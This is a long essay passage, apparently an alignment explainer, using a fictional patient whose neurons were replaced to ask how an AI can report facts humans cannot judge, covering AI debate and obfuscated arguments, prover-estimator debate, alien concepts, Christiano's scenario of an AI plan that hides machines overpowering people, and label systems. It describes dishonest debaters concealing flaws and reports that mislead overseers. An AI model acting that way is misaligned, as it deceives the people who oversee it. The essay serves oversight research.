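A summary would shorten a long page, but there are 15,504 ways to choose five facts out of twenty, and whoever chooses can steer the reader by leaving out true statements. An AI that tried to choose fairly would keep the facts most likely to change the sister's verdict. To find them it would need a model of her verdicts, which would have the same weaknesses as when an AI uses such a model to search through plans. The clinic can at least measure what a summary loses. It could ask 200 volunteers for a verdict after five facts, then show them all twenty and ask again. If 30 of them change their minds, the summary left out something that matters to about one reader in seven.

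Another remedy is to divide the judgement among many people, each judging a small part. This works when the verdict on the whole follows from the verdicts on the parts. Ten hospitals can each count the patients killed by a drug who would have recovered without it, and someone can add up the counts. A long calculation is correct exactly when both halves are correct, so people can keep halving it until each person has a single line to check.

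Survival is harder to split into smaller questions. Suppose the clinic divides Ruth's year into 365 days and asks a different person about each one, "Did the patient survive today?" The surgeons replaced one in 365 of her neurons that day, she woke up and ate her supper, and nearly everybody says yes. If she survived each day, it seems to follow that she survived the year. But the sister, who denies that Ruth survived the year, may be unable to name a day on which Ruth died. Splitting the question by days assumes that surviving each day adds up to surviving the year, which is what she and her brother-in-law disagree about, so the clinic would have settled their disagreement by how it divided the work. Parfit's series of cases ran into the same difficulty.

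Small doubts add up. If each of 365 people is 99 per cent sure of a yes, and their doubts are independent, the chance that all of them are right is under 3 per cent, though a tired official might still record the result as "unanimous".

### Two AIs and a judge

Debate lets a person judge a question without relying on a single summary or fully dividing up the work. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, with the winner receiving the reward. Each AI has a reason to look for the weakest point in the other's argument, so the judge only has to look at the points where they disagree. If one AI writes a large program and the other claims that it contains a bug, the argument may narrow to which version of a library is installed on a particular machine, and the judge can settle that without reading the program.

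Early experiments were encouraging. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had non-experts judge debates about difficult reading-comprehension questions, and they were right 88 per cent of the time. Rahman and colleagues then tried subjects on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical, and asked them to judge statements such as that homemade cloth masks are less effective than surgical ones at blocking bacteria and viruses. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question either of them. In others a single copy argued for an answer chosen at random, so it was wrong half the time.

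| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Two AIs debating | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| One AI adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |

The single adviser did the most damage when it was wrong and the person had been right. Only 49 per cent of those people kept the correct answer. Debate helped both mainstream and sceptical judges by about seven points. Its advantage over a single adviser was 15 points for mainstream judges but was not statistically significant for sceptical ones.

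The comparison makes debate look a little better than it should, since nobody would deliberately use the alternative, an adviser that argues the wrong side half the time. After a debate, people still misjudged three statements in ten. The statements were also controversial only among the public. Experts had checked each one's true-or-false label against scientific papers, and without those labels Rahman and colleagues could not have shown that anyone improved.

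### A flaw that neither side can find

Debate depends on the honest debater being able to point to the other side's mistake. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that the honest debater often can't. In tests with people in both roles, a dishonest debater could build a long argument that contained a fatal error without either debater knowing where it was.

They illustrate this with the question of whether RSA-2048, a very large number, has any prime factors smaller than itself. A quick test can show that a number has such factors without finding them, so the honest debater runs the test and offers a proof that it is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no such factor below X and none above it. One of these claims is false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to show which one, and no known method does that quickly. The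 dishonest debater can also say that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. If the judge checks pieces of both arguments at random, nearly every piece looks fine.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge in practice, because the two arguments look so different. The physics questions in their experiments worried them more. In one honest argument, each side already had about thirty claims when less than half of the argument had been written out. The largest gap between the debaters' probabilities for any of the final claims was about 100 per cent against 96. A judge would often have had to be at least 99 per cent sure to side with the honest debater.

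Writing out every step would expose the error, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that even an AI's short argument may be too long for the AI to produce in a form people can check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search, or if it would take many mistakes to make it wrong.

### Paying for honest doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, changed the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, says how probable each smaller claim is. The prover then picks a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and breaks that claim into smaller ones in the next round. In the last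 round, a person judges the final claim directly, and the prover is rewarded by the size of the estimator's error, or penalized by that amount if it named the wrong direction.

Suppose the prover says that the device copied all of Ruth's brain, and divides the brain into ten regions. In fact the copying failed in one region, and neither AI can tell which. Under the old rules the opponent had to choose a region to attack, and nine times in ten it would choose a sound one and lose. Now the estimator can give every region a probability of 90 per cent. If the prover picks a region and says "too low", it gains 0.1 when the region is sound and loses 0.9 when it isn't, which averages out at

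0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can't gain from a flaw that it has hidden even from itself. If the device had copied all ten regions, the same move would have gained 0.1 every time, so an honest prover does better. The prover also gets an opening reward, which grows with the probability that the estimator gives to its main answer.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest prover can expect at least a certain reward whatever the estimator does, if it can answer all the smaller claims and its argument is stable. They also prove that for any prover there is an estimator, with computing power not too far above the prover's, that limits the prover's average reward in proportion to how often its answers are right. Training that rewards the prover should therefore push it towards correct answers.

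"Stable" here means that if each smaller claim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the chance that the main answer changes is at most ρ × ε, for some modest number ρ. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug favour it and the main claim is that most of them do. Reversing that claim would require overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ = 4. A claim that fails if any one of ten parts fails has ρ = 10. The number of debates needed before any learning can happen in training grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, so three rounds would need about 64 debates in the first example and 1,000 in the second.

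An unstable argument loses even when it is correct, because the rules can't distinguish it from a dishonest one. The guarantee also holds only on average, so a judge may still side with the wrong AI on a particular question. Each round can contain only a few claims, because the estimator must consider every combination of true and false among them, and the number of combinations grows quickly, as it did for the sister. The estimator's computing time includes a factor of 2 to the power of three times the number of claims, which is 512 for three claims and more than a billion for ten.

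These are theorems about idealised AIs. The first version of the main theorem defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave the question of how well real language models can be trained this way to future experiments.

### Debating a question that has no answer

None of this applies directly to "did she survive?", because in the proofs every question has a correct yes-or-no answer, and a prover succeeds by giving it. If Ruth's survival is indeterminate, that question has no correct answer, and rewarding the majority opinion would again only teach the AIs to predict the vote.

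A definition can make the question answerable, but the answer may still be unstable. Under the Psychological Criterion, a second copy of a person would reverse the verdict, so a report could be right about a thousand memories and still give the wrong verdict because a device in Jakarta had made another copy.

Barnes and Christiano's own rules are a little more promising. They noticed that it can be unclear whether a statement is true (their example is "The King of France is bald", when France has no king), so their debaters argue about which of two answers is better. An AI could then defend "it depends on what you mean by 'survived', and here is what follows on each meaning" against an opponent who says flatly that she did. The judge is free to prefer the first answer, but may not, since a flat answer is easier to remember.

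They also have a rule against shifting meanings. The judge's side saves a copy of each debater as it was when it made a statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what it meant. Suppose an AI says early on that Ruth "survived" because her memories did, and later argues that her life insurance needn't pay out because she "survived". Its opponent can ask the earlier copy whether the word covered someone with no living neurons. To win, the AI must stick to one meaning or admit that it changed the meaning.

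Debate could also test whether the sister has read enough. One AI looks for facts that might make her say "survived", and the other looks for facts that might make her say "died". Each may add three to the page. Nobody needs to know the right verdict to score them, because she can say whether a new fact changed her mind. Each AI would be trying to win, so it might pick the most upsetting fact over the most important one, and her answer wouldn't show which it had picked. But if neither can find a fact that changes her mind, she can stop reading, even if she has concluded that she doesn't know what to say.

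## What if human language has no words for the facts?

So far, every line on Ruth's page has been in ordinary English. But the clinic's predictor may track something in the electronic neurons that no English word describes. The AI could leave it out, use the nearest familiar word or invent a new one. The best choice depends on how far the fact is from anything people can understand.

Some facts have no name only because nobody has noticed them. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, imagine a community whose members have started dying younger. Researchers give an AI medical records, weather reports, crime figures and traffic data, and it picks out a common factor. If the factor is an undiscovered disease, doctors can study the patients, name the disease and teach students to recognise it.

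The factor might instead cut across categories such as "disease" and "violence", so nobody can work out what sort of thing it is. People could still learn what it does. If the AI's warning light flashes for certain patients, a flock of birds and a spell of high pressure, and deaths follow, people know to avoid whatever makes it flash. Eighteenth-century doctors knew smallpox in this way. They saw that it spread and that survivors didn't catch it again, but they knew nothing about viruses.

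Other facts might be impossible for us to understand. Cappelen and Dever describe an AI that draws maps and keeps redesigning its methods. It merges space, time and politics in a geometry unlike ours, until nobody can recognise the results as maps or translate them into anything else.

When we have no words for a fact, it is hard to tell whether people will ever be able to describe it. A doctor in 1750 might have thought that nobody would ever know what smallpox was, and he would have been wrong.

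### Tiny machines that leave a trace

In 2021 Christiano considered an AI whose plan involves tiny machines that people have no concept of. When the AI translates the plan into human terms, it leaves out the machines, just as a translation for people who had never heard of bacteria would mention only that Alice is ill. The translated plan shows people in charge, even though the machines could easily overpower them and computers built from the machines are steering the future. As a result, people who ask "Are we in control?" may get the wrong answer.

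Christiano first expected this to be a severe problem but came to think it was probably manageable, though he was not confident. To corrupt people's thinking, the machines must change something that people can describe. Suppose they bias events in people's brains so that people choose to make more paperclips. Each event looks random, but together the events favor paperclips, and people can understand that bias without knowing its cause. People who were relying on the events being random would then know that they can't trust their conclusions.

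Suppose the firm that made Ruth's neurons built in a slight preference for its own products. When the December patient would otherwise be equally likely to buy either of two brands, she buys the firm's brand 51 per cent of the time. In 10,000 such choices, she would buy it about 5,100 times. Chance alone would produce a total that high about once in forty tries, so the result is suspicious but weak evidence. If many patients made 100,000 choices between them, the total would be about 51,000, which chance would produce less than once in a billion tries. People could then tell that something was influencing the patients' choices without understanding the neurons. But they would have to think of counting brands, so the AI must volunteer what it knows, which narrow elicitation doesn't require.

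Christiano considered the objection that an AI might know about the machines without knowing what they will do decades later. He replied that if the AI is causing the damage or could prevent it, it must be reasoning about the long run somehow, and people need an honest version of that reasoning. If the reasoning instead happens inside computers made of tiny machines, the AI must either understand why those computers will have their effect or simulate them, and it could translate what it learns. Better words wouldn't help if the AI can't foresee the damage at all.

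He concluded that events we can't understand are a problem only if they have consequences we do understand, as long as people can otherwise keep up with their AI. People who stay safe and think well will eventually learn about the machines too.

### When nothing shows afterwards

This argument works for questions of control, because losing control affects what happens, but questions of survival are harder. Suppose another clinic puts a patient's whole brain through a change that lasts one second. In the AI's world model, what happens during that second fits neither the description that the brain stays intact nor the description that it breaks up and reassembles. Afterwards the tissue is alive, every memory is there, and no test can distinguish the patient from someone who has had a nap.

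Nobody can point to a bad consequence, but Ruth's sister thinks that Ruth lives only as long as the living creature does, so she wants to know whether the creature lived through that second. Ruth's husband doesn't mind, because the memories arrived by a reliable route. An AI that left that second out of its report because it had no noticeable effects would be siding with her husband.

Harm raises a similar difficulty when it depends on an experience unlike ours. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel asked what it is like to be a bat, which finds its way by making high-pitched cries and listening for the echoes. He thought that bats have experiences, that we can't imagine what perceiving by echo is like for them, and that there may be facts no human language can express. He allowed that we can say a bat feels some kind of pain, fear or hunger, but he thought we can't grasp the specific character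 of the feeling. He hoped that people might one day describe the structure of an experience to creatures unable to have it.

The electronic neurons might produce a state that is neither pain nor pleasure. If patients remember it, the AI can report what they do about it. For example, it might report that 44 of the 50 patients who remember the state asked for a drug to prevent it next time. Ruth's sister could learn a good deal from that without knowing what the state is like.

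Even if the state leaves no memory and changes nothing later, it could still be a harm. A drug that paralysed a patient and erased her memory without relieving her pain would harm her even if she woke up cheerful. We can judge that case because we know what pain is. For the unknown state, the AI could report how long it lasted and which known states it most resembles, but nobody could check the comparison against the patient's behaviour.

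### Taking orders from ants

Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, points out that no human can give an example of an option that humans could never have dreamed of. He instead imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and he writes the servants' memoirs. In one, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on vast farms, release them beside the ant colonies and spear them. The ants could not have forbidden this because they have no concept of a farm, and the humans could not explain it to them afterwards.

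In the memoir closest to an AI that only reports facts, the humans are allowed to inform the ants but not to act for them. They can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, so the ants are helpless when a fungus strikes. In another memoir, the humans are allowed to act, but only in ways that ants can recognise. They lead infected ants away from the nest but can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.

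Finally, a council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans do, such as that time passes more slowly on a very fast spaceship. Conitzer doubts that this question has a meaning, since ants that could understand such things would have to be different from actual ants. Ruth's sister may face a mild version of this problem. If she could understand the one-second change only by becoming someone who thinks very differently, it is unclear why that person's verdict should count as hers.

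Conitzer also considers the reply that AI may not come to understand much that people can't, since perhaps people, with language, culture and some help from AI, could eventually learn anything important. He thinks nobody can be confident of this, and gives the example of quantum physics, which people still struggle to understand intuitively after a century. But physicists can calculate with the theory, and engineers build lasers with it. The ants can't do anything like that with what they know of the fungus. They also can't add words to their language or pass a half-understood idea to the next generation, as people did with smallpox. The analogy shows how badly a report could fail, but it doesn't show that we are in the ants' position.

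### Do different minds find the same concepts?

Whether an AI's facts will be alien to us depends partly on where concepts come from. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth expects that a capable AI would share most human concepts, an idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, expects an AI's concepts to be fundamentally alien. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at perhaps 10 to 20 per cent. If he is, a faithful translation of a human concept into the AI's concepts might be too long to fit inside the AI.

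In the first comment under the post, the writer, apparently Yudkowsky, says he would not be surprised if an AI had a concept of electrons. He expects human and AI concepts to overlap less when they concern what one can do with things, and much less when their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. One example is "easy to understand", since an AI might have no notion of effort. Another commenter replied that an AI has to model what people value to predict what they do.

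Both may be right about Ruth. An AI would probably share our concepts of neurons and signals, which would help it report the facts. It could also learn which people would say "she survived" about which patients, without using a concept of survival to guide its own decisions. Experience is the most worrying case, because an AI may model brains very well yet have no concept that matches "what it was like for her".

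Some evidence suggests that different learners develop shared concepts. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued that as neural networks improve, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even when one has learned from pictures and another from text. Chess is a cleaner test because AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned only by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) nevertheless found that researchers could detect many human chess concepts in its network.

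But every chess player has the same board, rules and aim, whereas people judging survival don't agree on what they are trying to track. Searching a network for human concepts also can't reveal how much else the network contains. And agreement in ordinary cases may not last in strange ones. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies another chess model, which has a rating of 2750 in standard chess, the level of a top grandmaster. It plays much closer to amateur level in Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces on the back row. This drop doesn't prove that the model's concepts changed, but it does show that good results in familiar positions are weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar cases are also where people need help with the word "survived".

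### Four world champions go back to school

If an AI has a concept that people lack, perhaps people can learn it from the AI. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for such concepts. They kept those that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. They then taught these concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

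In the lessons, each player first solved chess puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A preprint of the study, *Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero* (2023), gives the scores.

| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 0% | 42% |
| Player 2 | 33% | 58% |
| Player 3 | 25% | 42% |
| Player 4 | 38% | 44% |

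All four players improved, but each saw only 36 to 48 puzzles across the three stages. If the stages were equally long, the fourth player's gain was one puzzle, from six out of sixteen to seven. No group practised without AlphaZero's answers, so some of the gain may come from getting used to the puzzles. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept.

A move counted as correct if AlphaZero preferred it. This is reasonable in chess, because AlphaZero plays better than any human and games have winners. The question of survival has no comparable outcome to check answers against. Suppose the clinic's AI showed Ruth's sister forty patients, with its verdict on each, until she could predict its verdict on new ones. She would have learned its verdicts much as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's moves, but no result could show whether she now judged better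 or had only learned to agree.

The method is more useful for facts. The AI could show her recordings of patients who are in the strange new state and patients who are not, until she could tell them apart. She would then know which state the report was about, and she could still decide for herself whether it meant that Ruth was gone.

### A word called "lack"

Once people can recognise the state, they will want a name for it. Cappelen and Dever imagine the word "gloobish", defined as whatever feature the AI picks out when its red light flashes. Such a word is easy to define, but we learn very little from it about the feature. We could likewise define "iliadic" as whatever the opening of the *Iliad* means in Greek, and still not know what that meaning was.

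They would rather have "gloobish" mean the same as the AI's own signal. How people could do this depends on what gives the signal its meaning. If the meaning comes from causal contact with other users, people might acquire it by dealing with the AI for long enough. If it comes from conventions of trust and truthfulness, they might not be able to, because an AI may be incapable of joining such conventions.

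The alternative is to find the closest thing we can already say. "Ouch" expresses a pain without stating anything, while "I am in pain" states that there is one. Someone who understood only statements could get by if he treated "ouch" as "I am in pain", though he would miss something. Cappelen and Dever suggest handling harm this way. If an AI has no concept of harm, we could look for one of its concepts that depends on facts about human flourishing and plays a similar role.

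They also warn that an AI that prints "Lucie is high risk" might be using the English words to mean something else. Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found a small example in a real model. They added a new word to the language model Gemma-3-4B-IT and adjusted only the numbers that represent the word. When they then asked for the kind of answer the new word described, the model gave a single sentence.

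They then asked the model for ten synonyms of the word, and one was "lack". Adding "Give me a lack answer" to questions made the replies substantially shorter, according to *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, because they work on the model but make little sense to people.

A report on Ruth could contain a word like this. If the AI wrote that she "felt a lack" in March, her sister would think of grief or loneliness, but the AI might mean short bursts of signals. If asked to define the word, the AI might only use other words that are just as easy to misread. The clinic could test a word by giving it to volunteers, asking what they expect the patient to do next, and comparing their answers with the record. If the word passes, people can use it to predict how a patient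 will behave, but the test can't establish whether a patient in that state has survived.

Machines can also mishandle new words. The follow-up paper cites a 2024 study in which replacing one word in a sentence with a newly coined near-synonym nearly halved machine translation quality on average. So if people coin a word for a state of the electronic neurons, the clinic should check that the AI uses it the way they do.

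### What a model can put into words

The AI itself may be unable to put some of the information it uses into words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) studied this in Anthropic's Claude models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they measured how activity at each layer of the network affects the chance that the model will produce the word, immediately or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They could then divide the model's internal representation of a concept into a part that the model is ready to put into words and a remainder.

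The part that can be put into words accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. To test its effect, the researchers asked a model to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they replaced part of the representation of its choice with the matching part for another item, such as rugby for soccer. Swapping the part that can be put into words placed the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder at the same strength.

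Much of the remaining 93 per cent of what a model knows seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, so it isn't all alien. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a similar example in people, the brain circuits that adjust your posture while you read. The method finds only concepts that match a single word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary, so it can't show whether a model has concepts that no word fits.

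A model can put some of the information it uses into words only when someone asks about it. Claude can break lines of text at the right width, which requires keeping track of their length. While Claude did this, Gurnee and colleagues found no numbers in the part of its processing that it can put into words. When they asked how long a line was, numbers appeared there and Claude answered. A question on the clinic's fixed list might therefore bring out a fact that the AI would otherwise use without being able to mention it.

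In another test, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the wordable part. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. So the clinic's AI could predict the December patient's behaviour correctly while giving a wrong account of her, and its good predictions would not show that its verdict was sound.

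Gurnee and colleagues also suppressed the strongest content that models could put into words while the models described their own experience. The models still wrote fluently, but in a detached, mechanical way. The same happened when the models described how a person feels when she opens a letter from someone she hasn't heard from in years. The AI's descriptions of what the December patient feels may depend on the same small part of the model, and they could be vivid whether or not she feels anything.

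## What can an AI do when people cannot judge the facts themselves?

Suppose Ruth's sister has read the page about the year of new neurons and asked all her questions, and she still can't say whether Ruth survived. Or suppose an official has to settle 4,000 such cases by Friday. In either case, the AI has to offer something besides the facts. The table lists five things it could tell the sister. Most of the details come from the page about Ruth, but the forecast of her opinion and the numbered category are fictional.

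| What the AI does | What it says |
|---|---|
| Gives conditional verdicts | "If survival requires living brain tissue, the patient did not survive (99%). If it requires only an unbroken chain of memories, plans and traits, whatever the cause, and no second copy, the patient survived (at least 64%)." |
| Predicts her verdict | "If you studied cases like this one for a year, you would conclude that Ruth survived (70%)." |
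| Applies an agreed category | "Category 3: no living neurons, most memories kept, no known second copy. The clinic continues the January patient's medical record, and a court decides about property." |
| Asks about her purpose | "What do you need the answer for?" |
| Abstains | "Not yet. The answer may depend on whether anyone has built a second brain, and the firm has not said whether it kept the data." |

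### One answer for each definition

A conditional verdict answers the question under a stated definition, so the AI only has to work out what follows from that definition. The 64 per cent in the table comes from two claims on the page of facts. Parfit's chain holds if the links from one day to the next never fall below half the usual number. The AI is 75 per cent sure that about six-tenths of the usual links survived even the worst day, when the bleed happened. It is 85 per cent sure that nobody has built a second brain. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both conditions hold is at least 0.75 × 0.85, or about 64 per cent.

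People could define survival in many other ways, but the AI needn't list them all. Suppose a definition can require any combination of six things: living brain tissue, most of the memories, most of the plans, the same character, no second copy, and someone who feels. That makes 63 definitions. Under the 32 that require living tissue, the patient has not survived, and the patient probably has each of the other five things. The AI can therefore tell the sister that the answer depends largely on whether she thinks living tissue is necessary. It can treat thresholds similarly. Instead of deciding how many memories count as "most", it can say that the patient passes any test that requires 70 per cent of them or fewer.

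The patient may still fail a test that requires all five. The page lists confidences of 97 per cent for the memories, 90 for the plans, 80 for character, 85 for the missing copy and 80 for feeling. If the doubts were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 47 per cent, so an AI that answers "probably" to each question would have to answer "probably not" to someone who requires all five.

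The sister makes the value choice when she picks a definition, and she can see that choice and change her mind. Whoever lists the definitions has already made a smaller choice, since she won't learn what follows from a definition left off the list. People can also choose a definition because it gives the answer they want. Ruth's life insurer would prefer a definition on which she survived, and her pension fund would prefer one on which she died. But the most common problem is probably that people don't have a definition. The sister may understand what follows from each one and still not know which one she accepts.

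### What she would say after a year of study

The AI could instead predict what the sister would conclude if she learned more and thought about it longer. Similarly, Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. ARC's chain of delegates also relies on predicting what later versions of a person would decide.

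But the sister could learn the same facts in different ways. One course might begin with a patient who has one neuron replaced, then two, and ask after each step whether the patient is still there. By the time every neuron has been replaced, the sister has said yes so often that a no would seem arbitrary. Another course might begin with a patient whose brain the surgeons destroyed and copied in an afternoon. Once the sister has agreed that the copy is somebody else, the course spreads the same work over a week, a month and then a year. Neither course contains a false statement. The AI might correctly predict that the sister would say "survived" after the first course and "died" after the second, so its forecast depends on which course it assumes.

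Somebody also has to decide what counts as learning. If the sister had lunch with the December patient every Sunday for a year, she would probably end up calling her Ruth. The lunches may have taught her who the woman is, or only made her fond of the woman. The AI can't settle this by predicting more accurately.

The person who designs the imaginary course therefore makes a large part of the value choice, and the sister can't see that choice if she hears only "you would conclude that Ruth survived". The choice is also hard to undo because the forecast can be self-fulfilling. If the sister trusts the AI, she has a reason to adopt her wiser self's opinion now and skip the studying. The AI could reduce the problem by making forecasts for several courses, written by people who disagree about survival. It should tell her whether she would reach the same verdict after all of them and, if not, how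 the courses differ.

The clinic could test the AI's forecasts by teaching real volunteers, though this wouldn't show which course was the right one. It would also have to make sure that the AI wasn't a human simulator, which would predict the verdict of a well-read person who still believed a false log.

### Labels that a profession agrees on

Radiologists have already moved from free description to fixed labels. In the 1980s they described mammograms (breast X-rays) in their own words. *The ACR BI-RADS® Experience* (Burnside, Sickles and colleagues, 2009) recounts that the American Medical Association complained of unintelligible descriptions and ambiguous recommendations. According to *How to improve your breast cancer program*, many reports could not be classed as either positive or negative. Health Imaging's *Mammography Reporting* quotes a summary of what doctors were saying about these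 reports, "we don't know what the take-home message is", which Ruth's sister might also say about her page.

The American College of Radiology responded with the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). It includes a dictionary of terms for what radiologists see, and radiologists are supposed to end each report with one category. *How Does ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Change the Radiologist's Approach?* (Kaplan and Aydemir, 2026) gives the range of probabilities of cancer that each category covers.

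| Category | Chance of cancer | Usual next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0: incomplete | not yet assessed | more images, or comparison with old ones |
| 1: negative | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 2: benign | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 3: probably benign | up to 2% | another look in six months |
| 4: suspicious | over 2% and under 95% | biopsy |
| 5: highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | biopsy or treatment |
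| 6: cancer already proven by biopsy | known | treatment |

These categories contain value choices. Setting the biopsy threshold at 2 per cent rather than 1 or 5 implies a view about how many needless biopsies are worth one earlier diagnosis. Category 5 exists because surgeons' representatives asked for it, and it let women who lived far from specialists in image-guided diagnosis go straight to an operation. Anyone can read the categories and argue about them, and the College has revised the system several times, but the last two editions were twelve years apart and an individual patient can't change the categories.

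The profession has also begun to separate the label from the decision. Each category used to come with its own recommendation, but the 2025 edition "uncouples" the two, so doctors can give two women in the same category different recommendations if their circumstances differ.

A 1994 editorial objected that expertise was "the heart of the problem, not terminology". The designers of BI-RADS replied that without standard terms nobody could collect the data needed to improve. Standard terms worked because a biopsy can show whether a radiologist was right, and the designers chose descriptive terms for how well they separated cancers from harmless findings. Kaplan and Aydemir cite a large series in which about 34 per cent of category 4 findings and 81 per cent of category 5 findings proved to be cancer. They take this as support for the BI-RADS ranges, although 81 per cent is well short of the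 95 per cent expected for category 5. But no comparable test can show whether a patient in category 3 of the clinic's scheme has survived, so a committee could choose labels that readers apply consistently and never learn that they were the wrong ones.

Consistency is hard enough. Researchers measure it with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

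If two radiologists agree on 70 cases in 100 and would agree on 50 by chance, κ is 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. Perfect agreement gives 1. Radiologists agree most about clear cases, and finer labels reduce their agreement. For breast ultrasound, *Interobserver and Intraobserver Agreement of Sonographic BIRADS Lexicon* found only fair agreement between readers on the final category. Agreement on category 5 was substantial, but opinions varied about categories 3 and 4. Radiologists can subdivide category 4 into 4A, 4B and 4C. Earlier researchers had found better agreement, partly because one group did not subdivide category 4 and another had very few patients in it.

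Readers also agree less on new terms than on familiar ones, and labels for patients with electronic neurons would all be new. *Inter-reader agreement of the BI-RADS CEM lexicon* covers mammograms taken after an injection of contrast dye. On the images that resemble ordinary mammograms, κ was 0.82 for spotting tiny calcium deposits and 0.50 for distortion of the tissue. Kaplan and Aydemir report values between 0.25 and 0.42 for some newer terms that describe how the dye spreads.

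Such differences can affect patients, as in assessments of breast density. *Qualitative Versus Quantitative Mammographic Breast Density Assessment* describes a comparison of 83 American radiologists. The share of mammograms each radiologist classed as dense ranged from 6.3 to 84.5 per cent, with a median of 38.7. A woman's label changed at her next mammogram 17.2 per cent of the time when a different radiologist assessed it, and 10 per cent of the time when the same one did. Some of the change may be real, since readings by the same radiologist were on average more than a year apart. Clinics in the United States must now notify women about their breast density, so the label determines what patients hear.

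A single AI would apply the labels more consistently than 83 radiologists, but it would also repeat any flaw in the labels at every clinic. Rewording the labels can also change the result. Kaplan and Aydemir imagine a 12-millimetre lump with a wavy outline. Under the 2013 edition, a radiologist would record a "microlobulated" margin, which counts as suspicious, and probably recommend a biopsy. The 2025 edition drops that term from mammography and calls the shape "lobulated", which is only slightly more suspicious than oval, so the lump may be assigned to a different category. Kaplan and Aydemir expect the new terms to make radiologists more consistent but say that nobody has shown this yet.

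A clinic that adopted categories for patients like Ruth should therefore keep the descriptions alongside the categories, so that it can reclassify old cases. Category 3 determines which medical record the clinic will use, but it doesn't help the sister decide whether to grieve.

### A label, a sentence or all the evidence

Fact-checkers have to choose between labels and explanations. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers from Argentina, India, Nigeria, Poland and other countries in the summer of 2024. Those who discussed labels such as "true" and "half-true" liked that readers understand them instantly, but one man complained that labels "make reality much simpler than it is". Some organisations instead publish verdicts of a sentence or more, where they can specify which part of a claim is false. The same man thought readers might remember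 such a verdict better, but worried that its wording, such as a loaded verb, could manipulate their emotions.

They disagreed about claims that nobody can verify. Some had dropped such stories, while others published them because readers learn something from hearing that no good data supports a popular belief. A Nigerian journalist said that in these cases "we put all the evidence, all the facts out there" and readers make up their own minds. The proposal for Ruth's case is the same, but he had in mind claims that evidence could settle if anyone had it.

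The fact-checkers were wary of AI tools that gave a percentage without a reason. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that a bare score would make him more sceptical of the tool, and that he would rather hear, for example, that a source's author had often had papers retracted. By that standard, the sister learns less from "probably feels these things (80%)" than from the remark after it, that the estimate depends on an untested theory of consciousness.

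Ten people interviewed in English can't represent a profession, but their answers suggest that the clinic's label could sensibly consist of a category, a sentence giving the reason, and links that let anyone retrace the steps. All ten stressed that readers should be able to retrace their work, and a few avoided paid software because readers couldn't use it to check the result. They also knew that some readers would remember only the word "true" or "false", however good the explanation. If the clinic's category has a name like "continuing patient", many families will remember only that name.

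### Asking what the answer is for

Suppose thieves grind the diamond in the vault to dust and leave the dust on the pedestal. It isn't clear whether the diamond is still in the vault, but the owner may only want to know whether she can still sell it. The AI can tell her that she can't, or not for much. If she wanted to set it in her grandmother's ring instead, the AI would tell her whether she still could. The AI doesn't have to decide whether dust can be a diamond in either case.

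To do this, the AI has to know what people want from diamonds as well as how to find them. A system that had learned only to recognise a diamond in ordinary cases would have no basis for switching to a question about money. Narrow elicitation doesn't require that switch, because it leaves out cases where the original question has become unclear.

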